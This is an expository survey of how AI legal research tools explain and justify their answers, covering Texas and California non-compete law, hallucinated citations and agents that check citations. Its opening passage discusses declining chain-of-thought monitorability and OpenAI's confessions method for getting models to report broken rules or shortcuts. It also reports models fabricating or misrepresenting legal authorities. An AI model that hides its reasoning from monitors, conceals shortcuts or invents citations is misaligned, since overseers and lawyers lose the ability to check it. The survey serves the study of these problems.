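draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and wants every leading laboratory to publish how long a task its models can complete without written steps. A correlation across models leaves some room for other causes, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides perplexity. The two findings together nevertheless make it hard to see the decline as a peculiarity of Astra.

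The design of the network can have the same effect. Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth" (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). A network with recurrent depth sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With 60 layers and four passes, it would take 240 steps instead of the usual 60, and the extra steps would leave no text to read.

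### Attempts to tie the text to the answer

One response is to reward honesty directly. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method called *confessions*, in which the model follows its answer with a separate report admitting any broken rules or shortcuts. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admissions don't lower the answer's score. This gives the model an incentive to be accurate, which it normally lacks when asked for a rationale. But scoring the report requires knowing the truth, and it is easier to establish whether the model broke a rule than whether one retrieved case influenced its answer. OpenAI now lists confessions and monitoring internal activity among the methods that could make up for less informative reasoning. It has also set itself a limit on how much worse monitoring may get without new evidence that its models are aligned.

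Li makes predictions depend on the explanation. One language model writes an explanation of the patterns in a dataset, such as which customers are likely to leave a company. A second makes predictions with the help of that explanation, and a third revises the instructions when the predictions are poor. The cycle repeats until the error levels off. The system uses several explanations that work about equally well. It predicted customer departures, patient survival and clicks on live video more accurately than the methods Li compared it with.

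Because the explanation comes before the prediction, an engineer can test its influence by editing it. However, Li defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships in the data, which may differ from those a given model uses. In Li's example, several networks and other models learned a simple credit-score formula from 10,000 simulated records. All were accurate, but the importance that SHAP assigned to the length of a person's credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4, while the true value was 31.25. Li treats this variation as a failure to recover the truth, but it could equally mean that the models had learned slightly different rules and SHAP described each correctly. US law requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit. An applicant refused by one of these models needs to know what that model relied on, even where it departs from the true formula.

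## What makes a legal answer correct

A lawyer who uses a research tool mainly needs to know whether its answer is right. To be right, a legal answer has to meet five conditions, which run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest:

1. The authority it cites (a statute, judgment or other legal source) exists.
2. The authority says what the answer claims it says.
3. The authority is in force in the relevant place and on the relevant date.
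4. It applies to the facts of this case.
5. The conclusion is one that a competent court could defend.

The Lexis+ AI answer that relied on *Casey* failed the third condition, and the hypothetical tool that cites *Miranda* to support same-sex marriage fails the second.

### One clause in two states

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving a job. Suppose a software engineer in Austin, Texas, and a colleague in her company's San Francisco office have the same contract, which bars them from working for any competitor in the United States for two years after they leave. Both ask a legal research tool whether the clause binds them.

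The tool would probably cite section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code and section 15.50 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code. Anyone can confirm within minutes that both exist, because the states publish their statutes online.

The second condition requires reading them. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids every contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, apart from a few exceptions, and requires courts to apply this to employee non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored". The Texas Legislature makes a non-compete enforceable if it belongs to an otherwise enforceable agreement and its limits on time, area and activity are reasonable and restrain the employee no more than the employer's business interests require.

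Judgments are easier to misstate than statutes. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception to section 16600 for narrow restraints, and an answer can safely cite the case for that. But an answer overstates the holding if it cites the case to show that employers can't use non-competes to protect trade secrets, because the court expressly left that question open. Vaquill's *California Non-Compete Section 16600 in 2026* (2026), a guide from a legal software vendor, quotes the relevant footnote.

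A tool could easily fail the third condition by relying on federal law. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule that would have banned most non-competes nationwide. An answer based on news from that spring might be that both employees were free to leave. But according to the FTC, a federal court in Texas blocked the rule in August 2024, two weeks before it was due to take effect, and the agency dropped its appeals in September 2025. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) then removed the non-compete rule from the federal code on February 12, 2026.

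State law changes too. Since September 1, 2025, a Texas non-compete can bind a nurse for at most a year and only within five miles of the nurse's main workplace. It must also let the nurse buy it out for no more than a year's pay. Vaquill compared the California sections with the legislature's website on October 6, 2026, and found that they had not changed during the year.

The fourth condition depends on facts the tool may not have. California's exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership or a limited liability company. If the San Francisco colleague had founded a startup and sold it to the company, a non-compete in the sale agreement could bind him, even though the one in his employment contract does not. In Texas, the answer would depend on whether the user is an engineer or a nurse.

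If the San Francisco colleague is an ordinary employee who has not sold a business interest, the fifth condition is easy to check, because no California court could defend enforcing the clause against him. The Austin engineer's case is harder because the Texas statute doesn't settle whether a two-year, nationwide restriction is reasonable. A court might uphold those limits if she knows the company's plans for a product it sells nationwide, but find them excessive if she maintains a minor internal tool.

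If the limits are excessive, a Texas court must rewrite the clause to make them reasonable and then enforce it, although the employer can't collect damages for anything the engineer did before the court rewrote it. A tool that answered "The clause is too broad, so it is void" would therefore reach the wrong conclusion, even if it was right that the clause is too broad.

Now suppose the engineer moves to California and joins a competitor there. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* makes void noncompete contracts unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed", but her old employer might sue in another state. In September 2024, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, upheld an order barring a former DraftKings employee from competing with the company anywhere in the United States for a year, although he had moved to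 California. Greenberg Traurig's *First Circuit Denies Extraterritorial Effect of California Noncompete Law* (2024) attributes the result to three facts: the employer was based in Massachusetts, the contract specified Massachusetts law, and the employee had not lived or worked in California before.

The engineer's situation is similar, but a First Circuit decision doesn't bind courts in Texas. The reach of the California section was also unsettled about a year after it took effect, when the law firm Fisher Phillips described several competing interpretations and noted that no California appellate court had ruled on them. A good answer would therefore include a warning that whether she can take the job may depend on which court hears the case first.

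### Why there is often no answer key

Mik (2024) argues in *Caveat Lector* that a legal tool can be tested against a set of correct answers only on factual questions, such as whether a case exists or when a court decided it. Open-ended questions often have no single "legal ground truth" because answering them requires interpreting and reconciling several sources. For these questions, Mik suggests asking whether an answer is feasible, meaning that it stays within the range of approaches the law allows. The fifth condition sets a similar standard.

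Under this standard, two different answers can both be correct. If a tool's first answer to the engineer is that a California court would refuse to enforce her clause, and its second is that a court elsewhere might enforce it, both could be right. An answer that California enforces sufficiently short non-competes against ordinary employees is still plainly wrong. Mik also points out that experienced lawyers will find more errors than people without legal training, so a tool's measured error rate depends partly on who checks its answers.

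Philosophers of law disagree about why answer keys are so hard to write. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a clear core of meaning and an uncertain edge, a feature he called *open texture*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle. The word "reasonable" in the Texas statute leaves even more cases uncertain. Hart thought that existing law does not settle such cases, so the judge has discretion to choose a result much as a legislator would, though within narrower limits. If Hart is right, the question of whether two years is reasonable for the Austin engineer may have no correct answer until a court gives one.

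Ronald Dworkin replied that law contains principles as well as rules. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the judges relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin held that the right answer to a hard case follows from the best justification of the law as a whole. He imagined a judge named Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who could find it. He concluded that hard cases nearly always have a right answer, even when real lawyers can't agree on it or prove it.

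(Mik's draft cites Dworkin's essay *No Right Answer?* for the view that most cases have no single correct answer. Dworkin argues the opposite there, so the citation fails the second condition, and a human scholar wrote it.)

When judges disagree, Dworkin's view implies that at least one of them has made a mistake, while Hart's allows that there may be no mistake at all. For someone who needs an answer key, the practical result is nearly the same, because even if Dworkin is right that a correct answer exists, nobody can consult Hercules, his imaginary ideal judge, to find out what it is.

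How often judges disagree depends heavily on the court. Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner found in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011) that at least one judge dissented in only a few percent of federal appeals court decisions, but in well over half of Supreme Court decisions. The appeals court figure probably understates disagreement, because they also found signs that judges there avoid dissenting to save effort and stay on good terms with colleagues. Dissent is more common at the Supreme Court because it tends to choose difficult cases.

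Judges who sit alone can differ much more. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared immigration judges in the same Miami court. One granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. The gap doesn't measure disagreement about the law alone, because the judges heard different applicants and asylum often depends on whether the judge believes the applicant's story. But differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

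All these figures come from disputes that reached a court, and people seldom litigate when the answer is obvious. The San Francisco colleague's question would probably never reach one. An answer key is therefore realistic for much of everyday law, but much less so for the contested questions on which clients most need a lawyer.

### Why the reasons matter

Suppose the tool tells the San Francisco colleague that his clause is void because two years is too long. The conclusion is right, but the reason is wrong, since the length of the restriction doesn't matter under California law. A test that scored only conclusions would mark the answer correct, but a lawyer who relied on that reason for the next client, whose clause lasts six months, would give wrong advice.

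A court's reasons matter in similar ways. The losing side needs them to appeal, and later courts follow a judgment's reasoning as well as its result. Having to give reasons may also improve the decision, which Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify as one purpose of reason-giving in law. A judge who tries to write down the argument for a conclusion may discover that the argument doesn't work.

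Mik holds that the correctness of a legal answer can't be separated from its explanation. A lawyer may find an argument baffling at first and accept it after seeing the reasoning, so judging the answer requires the reasons. An explanation, for Mik, is the reasoning behind an answer and the sources it relied on. Mik dismisses accounts of which neurons were active as uninformative. It is less clear what this view requires of a language model, but if a model supplies its reasoning and sources, someone has to check them too.

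This argument is convincing for the last two conditions but not for the first three. Nobody needs the tool's reasoning to find out that the FTC rule is gone. For the fourth and fifth, a lawyer does need reasons, but they don't have to be the ones that produced the answer. If the tool gave only a conclusion about the Austin engineer's clause, a Texas employment lawyer could work out the arguments for and against it and judge whether a court could accept it. What correctness requires is therefore a justification, and the model's own route to the answer is optional. (Mik also argues that language models can't reason about law, which is hard to maintain about the models of 2026, but the argument about legal correctness doesn't depend on it.)

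Wehnert (2023), in *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*, starts from this distinction and proposes that legal tools justify their answers instead of explaining themselves. A search component would look in trusted documents for passages relevant to each claim the model makes. A classifier would then label each passage as supporting or contradicting the claim, and the user would see both kinds and judge the claim. Showing the contrary evidence is meant to keep people from looking only for confirmation.

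For the engineer who moved to California, such a tool could show section 16600.5 alongside the DraftKings decision, which is most of what a lawyer would want to see first. It could also have caught the *Casey* error if its search had found *Dobbs*.

Wehnert acknowledges that both the search and the classifier can make mistakes that affect the user's decision. Even with better components, the Texas statute would neither support nor contradict the claim that two years is reasonable for this engineer, because it supplies a standard that someone has to apply. Even when the evidence clearly points both ways, the user has to know how much each source counts, since one binding judgment can outweigh twenty articles. The proposal therefore helps most with the first three conditions. Wehnert presents it in a position paper and leaves it to later work to find out whether legal experts would accept such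 tools.

A third view concerns decisions by public authorities. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend the *Universal Inscrutability Argument*. According to this argument, we understand the mechanics of a human brain no better than those of a language model, so the law should require of AI only the explanations it already requires of officials. Sarid and Ben-Zvi object that administrative law requires the reasons an official actually considered. They argue that people can report those reasons when asked, whereas an AI system has no motives to report.

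Slosser and Olsen reply that a legal explanation concerns the institution's reasons for a decision, not the private motives of the person who made it. An official defending a refusal reconstructs the case for it under the rules, whatever they were thinking at the time. People also tend to invent explanations for their behavior afterwards, which Slosser and Olsen consider a major reason the law came to require reviewable reasons. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, also doubts the argument that opaque machines can't give the kind of explanation the law requires.

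The reply works well for a research tool. Whether the clause binds the engineer doesn't depend on what caused the tool's answer, just as a lawyer's wish to win doesn't make a sound argument unsound. The reply works less well for decisions about people, because courts sometimes ask whether the stated reasons were the real ones. An employer who gives a lawful reason for firing someone can still lose if the real reason was race. In 2019, the US Supreme Court refused to accept the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived it.

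Slosser and Olsen also suggest judging a system's reasons by something like a Turing test, in which readers try to tell a machine's output from a person's. That test measures plausibility, and "Two years is too long" would probably pass because it sounds like something a lawyer might say. To check whether the reasons are correct, reviewers would have to compare them with the law itself, which fits better with Slosser and Olsen's concern that institutions should guard against persuasive but false explanations.

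For some automated decisions, European law requires a true account of the process. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she could contest the decision. This mattered in her case because the information the company had given her indicated very good credit. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she could not be expected to follow it, but the company must still give an explanation however complex the system is. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator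 must see the information and decide how much to disclose. The ruling covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, so it would not normally apply to a research tool whose answers a lawyer reviews before acting on them.

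## Checking that cited authorities exist and say what is claimed

The first two conditions of a correct legal answer are that its authorities exist and that they say what it claims. Both should suit automation, because a checker can look up the case and read it. In tests, software now catches nearly all invented cases, but it raises many false alarms and is worse at noticing when a real case doesn't support the claim attached to it.

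### How often models invent cases

A hallucinated citation refers to a case that doesn't exist, or pairs the name of one case with the reference of another. *Who Checks the Citations?*, by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson of Princeton University, measured how often eight models produce them. Each was the default for free users of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers started from real court filings that contained hallucinated citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. One prompt is a request for an objection, with relevant cases, to a recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay court fees. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one.

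About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Citing more obscure cases doesn't seem to explain it either, since the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and included the most accurate model. Newer models also include more citations per document, so there is more to check even at the same error rate.

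These figures cover free models, the newest of which is a year old, so they don't measure how well the best current models perform. They are also a lower bound on citation errors, because the researchers did not count real cases cited for claims they don't support.

Such misuse is common in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 19, 2026. More than half were from 2026, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. A smaller British collection reached 100 entries the same month. Its compiler, the barrister Matthew Lee, cautions in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that it includes suspected and disputed cases. These totals depend on what judges and opponents notice, so they can't be turned into an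 error rate.

### Recalling a case and recognizing one

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) compared two skills in 21 models without search tools, using about 24,000 questions built from 1,000 US judicial opinions. In the recall tasks, the model reads a legal problem from one of these opinions and must name the authorities the court cited. In one version, the question supplies some of the authorities and the model must add the rest.

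No model scored above 7 out of 100 on either version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.80 and 6.35. Size helped a little. Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.82 on the first version, while a model in the same family with about a ninth as many parameters scored 1.47. A model trained specifically on legal text scored 3.77.

The scoring is harsh because it gives no credit for a different but equally good precedent, so a score of 7 doesn't mean that 93 percent of the citations were invented. The models also seldom declined to answer, which is more worrying. For 20 of the 21, more than 94 percent of the low-scoring answers to recall questions named a specific case or citation.

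Chen, Yin and Zhou then added an instruction not to guess and tested it on three small models. Llama-3.1-8B declined to give a citation 37 percent of the time, but Mistral-7B did so less than 2 percent of the time. Neither got better at finding the right authorities.

In the verification tasks, the model is given a citation or a case and must decide whether it is correct, and supply the right one if it isn't. Scores ranged from about 40 to 96. The researchers conclude that models are better at checking authorities than at recalling them, but their results give some reason to doubt this. In checking whether a case was the right authority, Mistral-7B had the top score of 96, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 91, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. This order would be very strange if the task measured knowledge of case law. Perhaps the small models tend to give whichever verdict is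 most often correct. A high score on this task is weak evidence that a model can check citations from memory, and a practical checker needs to look them up.

### Research tools that search first

With retrieval, a model doesn't have to recall cases from memory, but the commercial research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. Their definition of hallucination was broader than the Princeton test's because it also included false statements of law and real cases that don't support the answer.

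LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" in an advertisement that Magesh and colleagues quote. Read narrowly, the promise covers only the citations. The Lexis+ AI answer that relied on *Casey* would satisfy it, because its link led to a real case.

In a Princeton thesis, *Fact or Fiction?*, Ma (2025) examined outputs from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and found that the tool had improved since earlier tests but still hallucinated. Ma also gave five language models a question, an AI tool's answer and the sources it cited, and asked whether the answer contained anything false or unsupported. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did much better than the three Llama models, and Ma judges them reliable enough to serve as automated evaluators. Their task was easier than checking a citation from scratch because they were given the sources.

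Neither study covers the late 2026 versions of the tools. Errors from the tools still reach the courts. Demir recounts that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Five ways to get a citation wrong

A US case citation contains several facts. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the case begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. The second page number, called a pincite, gives the page of the relevant passage, and the parentheses give the court and the year. A brief may also quote the case or state what it decided, and any of these elements can be wrong while the others are right.

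Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they saw in court filings into five types, then created their own examples for a test:

| Error | Example from the test | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | A reference to "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series that doesn't exist | A database lookup |
| Name and reference don't match | *Boone v. Vinson* with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | A database lookup |
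| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of page 514 | The opinion, with page numbers |
| Misquotation | "Resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" | The text of the opinion |
| Misrepresentation | A claim about Kansas law that the case doesn't support | The text, and an understanding of it |

A dispute in Delaware shows how one type of error can turn into another. In January 2026, the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd* filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool. Their opponents pointed out made-up quotations, and the lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's July order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the correction removed quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. The brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, such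 as company directors, almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. That case concerns the use of company money for personal benefit, and the principle doesn't appear in it.

The lawyer maintained that the authorities were real, but the complaint was that they didn't say what the brief claimed. Removing the quotation marks made the errors harder to find. Software can search an opinion for a quoted sentence, but someone has to understand the opinion to see that a paraphrase is wrong.

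The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

The five types don't include citations to overruled cases. A brief that quoted *Casey* accurately, cited the right page and described the undue burden standard correctly would pass all five checks. CourtListener wouldn't catch this because it doesn't record whether a case is still good law.

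### How the checking agent works

To test citation checkers, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 short excerpts from appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and put errors into half of them. They added 300 statements by language models of what a case decided, 42 of which were correct. The full set contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which have an error.

The main checker is an agent, a language model that chooses its own next step and can use search tools. It works through an excerpt as follows:

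1. List every citation, quotation and claimed holding, and mark each one as pending.
2. Choose an action, such as looking up a reference in CourtListener, opening an opinion, searching its text or searching the web.
3. Use the result to update the list, marking items as correct or hallucinated when there is enough evidence.
4. Repeat until nothing is pending or 30 steps have passed.
5. Return the passages that seem wrong.

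The written list matters because the agent has to track many items at once. In an earlier design without the list, the agent lost track of its verdicts as the number of steps grew.

In one run, GPT-5 had to check *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. The number is a Westlaw identifier, and CourtListener had no match for it. GPT-5 searched the web, found a federal court document that cites the same case with the same number, and accepted the citation. The verdict was right and the method was sensible here, but it isn't safe in general, because a later document can repeat a false citation from an earlier one.

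In another run, the agent had to confirm that two phrases appeared on pages 608 and 609 of a Supreme Court decision. It found both phrases, but its copy had no page numbers. It marked the quotations as correct and left the page reference pending.

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and used 37 percent of them to search inside opinions it had already found. Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, used only 15 percent of its steps for such searches and nearly half for looking up references, which can't reveal a misquotation. The excerpts contain three or four citations on average, so GPT-5 needed between four and five steps per citation. At that rate, the longest brief the researchers collected, with more than 1,000 citations, would take well over 4,000 steps.

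### What the agent catches

Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The abstract of *Who Checks the Citations?* gives GPT-5's recall as 84.4 percent and its F1 score as 55.0 percent. Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

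$$P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.550\times0.844}{2\times0.844-0.550}\approx0.41$$

About six in ten of the agent's alarms were therefore false. The May 2026 version reported a recall of 82.8 percent and an F1 score of 60.5 percent, which imply a precision of about 48 percent.

The later version adds a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, running the model Opus 4.8. It missed more errors, with a recall of 62.8 percent, but 76.1 percent of its alarms were correct. Recall varied greatly with the type of error:

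| Error | GPT-5, May version | GPT-5, later version | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference don't match | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score for nonexistent cases probably overstates performance. The researchers cited invented series of law reports, which a checker can reject without knowing any cases. Language models often produce more believable fakes, with a real series and a plausible volume and page.

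Wrong page references were the hardest errors to catch. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post on the May results, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attributed this to a lack of information rather than the model's ability, since free databases often omit official page numbers. But the same model caught nearly three times as large a share in the later version, so missing page numbers can't have been the whole problem in May. They are still part of it, since about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. The shares caught are imprecise because the test has only about 50 wrong page references.

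The agent ran out of steps on about 30 percent of excerpts, partly because it often repeated a search that had found nothing instead of concluding that the citation was false. It also found more than ten mistakes that the briefs' human authors had made years earlier. For example, one brief cited volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* for a case in volume 276.

### Case law behind a paywall

US judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service holds them all. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases charge up to $100 a search. CourtListener could not match about a tenth of the references in the original briefs, mostly because those references used Westlaw or Lexis numbers.

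This gap causes false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and Claude Code flagged 11 percent. The stronger agents looked for other evidence before deciding. Claude Code often searched for the case's content instead of its number. Such a search can confirm that the case exists, but not that the number is right.

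Like the agents, people who can't afford a lawyer seldom have access to a commercial database. In Canada, a free database called CanLII holds most judgments, and one tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't assume that checking is that easy. But CanLII doesn't allow automated agents, so an open-source checker couldn't use it.

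### False alarms when errors are rare

A checker's precision depends on how many errors there are to find. In the test, nearly one citation in four had an error. A careful lawyer's brief should have far fewer, but the checker will still raise false alarms about the correct citations.

The size of this effect can only be estimated, because the researchers counted passages of text and not whole citations. An alarm might concern a case name, a page number or a quotation. Suppose that the number of false alarms grows with the number of correct citations. In the test, there were about 306 correct citations for every 100 with errors. GPT-5 would catch 84 of the 100 errors and, at a precision of 40.8 percent, raise another 122 false alarms. That is 0.40 false alarms per correct citation. If a share $e$ of citations have errors, then

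$$P=\frac{R\,e}{R\,e+a\,(1-e)}$$

where $R$ is recall and $a$ is the number of false alarms per correct citation. For Claude Code, $a$ is only 0.064.

| Citations with errors | Precision, GPT-5 | Precision, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the test set) | 41% | 76% |
| 10% | 19% | 52% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1's rate in the drafting test) | 13% | 41% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

In a brief with 100 citations and one error, GPT-5 would raise about 40 false alarms and have an 84 percent chance of catching the error. Claude Code would raise about six false alarms and have a 63 percent chance of catching it. A lawyer who has to read every case anyway might prefer GPT-5, but a court clerk who screens hundreds of filings could not work through that many false alarms.

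The true decline may be less steep. If a checker flags both a nonexistent case and the quotation attributed to it, that counts as one success and one false alarm. These false alarms would disappear along with the errors that cause them, and access to Westlaw would remove others. But even a much better checker would raise mostly false alarms on a brief with almost no errors.

### When no available authority fits

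When a model writing a brief searches for a case and doesn't find the right one, it should say so instead of citing the closest one. Demir tested whether models do this, using CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US opinions. In each passage, a court cites a case and summarizes its holding in brackets. The test hides the summary and asks the model to pick the right one from five. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

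Six language models chose a wrong holding in between 38 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86 percent (GPT-4o-mini) of those questions. Claude Haiku 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-4o-mini, chose wrongly in 81 percent. In one question, a court had declined to introduce a remedy that looked better in hindsight. All six models chose a holding from an unrelated case about whether someone had sought a remedy in time, which shares some of the passage's vocabulary. Most of these models are inexpensive, and Demir ran them with little reasoning, so larger models may do better.

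Demir also tested four *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a holding in 30 percent of the questions where none was correct. But it also rejected every option in 26 percent of the questions that had a correct holding, and no language model did this in more than 8 percent.

Combining the two kinds of model produced fewer wrong answers. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of all questions. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, the figure fell to 9.4 percent and the cost rose by about 1 percent. However, unnecessary reviews, in which a person has to look at a question although the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent.

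Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If a wrong citation is $k$ times as bad, the total harm per 100 questions, measured in unnecessary reviews, is $18.4k+3.0$ for Gemini alone and $9.4k+12.7$ for the pair. The pair is better when $k$ is above about 1.1. Demir knows of no measurement of $k$ for legal research, but an unnecessary review takes a lawyer a few minutes, and a wrong citation can lead to a fine.

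A model can choose correctly in this test without reading the passage. Given only the citation, the strongest models still picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance, because they had learned much of the case law in training. A checker that relies on case law learned in training may do well on famous cases but fail on obscure ones, which are also the hardest for a person to check.

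## Checking whether the legal reasoning is sound

An answer can cite real cases and describe them accurately, but its reasoning can still be unsound. The legal research tool could quote the Texas statute correctly but conclude that the Austin engineer's non-compete clause is void because it is too broad, when a court would have to rewrite it. To catch this, someone has to check whether each step of the argument follows from the law and the facts. Researchers have looked for such errors both in the reasons a model writes down and in the computation that produces its answer.

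### How lawyers mark an argument

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025), in *CourtReasoner*, asked AI research tools to write the reasoning section of a US court opinion. Each tool received the facts of a real appeal, a legal question and the side it had to argue for. US lawyers and paralegals then went through the result one citation at a time:

1. Is the cited authority relevant to the point?
2. If so, does the answer correctly state the conditions that the authority sets?
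3. If so, does the argument show that the facts meet those conditions?

A citation that fails one step doesn't go on to the next. In the engineer's case, an answer might pass the first step by citing section 15.50, then fail the second by leaving out the requirement that the clause belong to an otherwise enforceable agreement.

The lawyers marked 292 outputs based on 50 cases. The five tools included GPT-4o and Gemini with their "deep research" functions, and OpenAI's o3 with web search. More than 60 percent of the frontier models' outputs contained invalid arguments, and more than 53 percent had irrelevant citations. These are percentages of outputs, so a long answer with one bad argument counts the same as a short one full of them. Outputs averaged between 1,000 and 5,000 words. The tools date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

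Some errors would get past any citation checker. In *Visser v. Auto Alley*, o3 discussed whether a judgment was enforceable, but that question was never properly before the court. The parties had agreed to the judgment, and courts don't review such judgments on appeal unless there was fraud or a similarly serious defect.

Lawyers often have to argue the weaker side, and the tools did this less well. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o's arguments scored 3.08 for the side that had won in court and 2.25 for the side that had lost. Some of this gap may exist because the losing side had weaker arguments.

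Han and colleagues also deleted one fact at a time to see whether a tool could build a new argument without it. GPT-4o's score fell from 3.08 to 2.65 without the most important fact, but it fell almost as much, to 2.69, without the least important one, which should have mattered much less. The prompts for these tests also included an instruction not to reuse the court's own approach, which may explain more of the drop than the missing facts do.

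The markers disagreed most about whether an argument was valid. Two of them gave the same score 67 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the tool and the test.

### Turning a judgment into a marking scheme

Marking by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. The grader usually works from a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain. Writing a rubric for every case also takes a lawyer's time, but a court judgment already lists the issues and the court's conclusion on each.

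Lee, On and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used this to build LEGIT, a dataset of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, in which the answer to each question depends on the questions below it. In one case, a man died and was found with a rice cake in his mouth, and the beneficiaries of his insurance claimed 54 million won. The tree has three issues under the final order:

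- Must the insurer pay? The court said no.
  - Was the death sudden and fortuitous? Yes.
  - Did he suffocate on the rice cake, which would make the cause external? The evidence didn't establish this.

A model reads the facts, reasons about the case and predicts the order. Its score is

$$\text{score}=5o+\frac{2c}{N}+\frac{3k}{N}$$

where $o$ is 1 if the predicted order is right and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of issues, $c$ is the number the answer covers, and $k$ is the number it covers and decides as the court did. An answer that gets the order right, skips the question of suddenness and handles the other two issues correctly scores $5+1.33+2=8.33$ out of 10. (The paper's own illustration of this answer gives 8.67, which the formula can't produce.)

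GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models, at 5.71. The reasoning model o3 scored 5.36 and got the rice cake case wrong because it treated the paramedic's notes as proof of choking. All 12 models are from 2025 or earlier.

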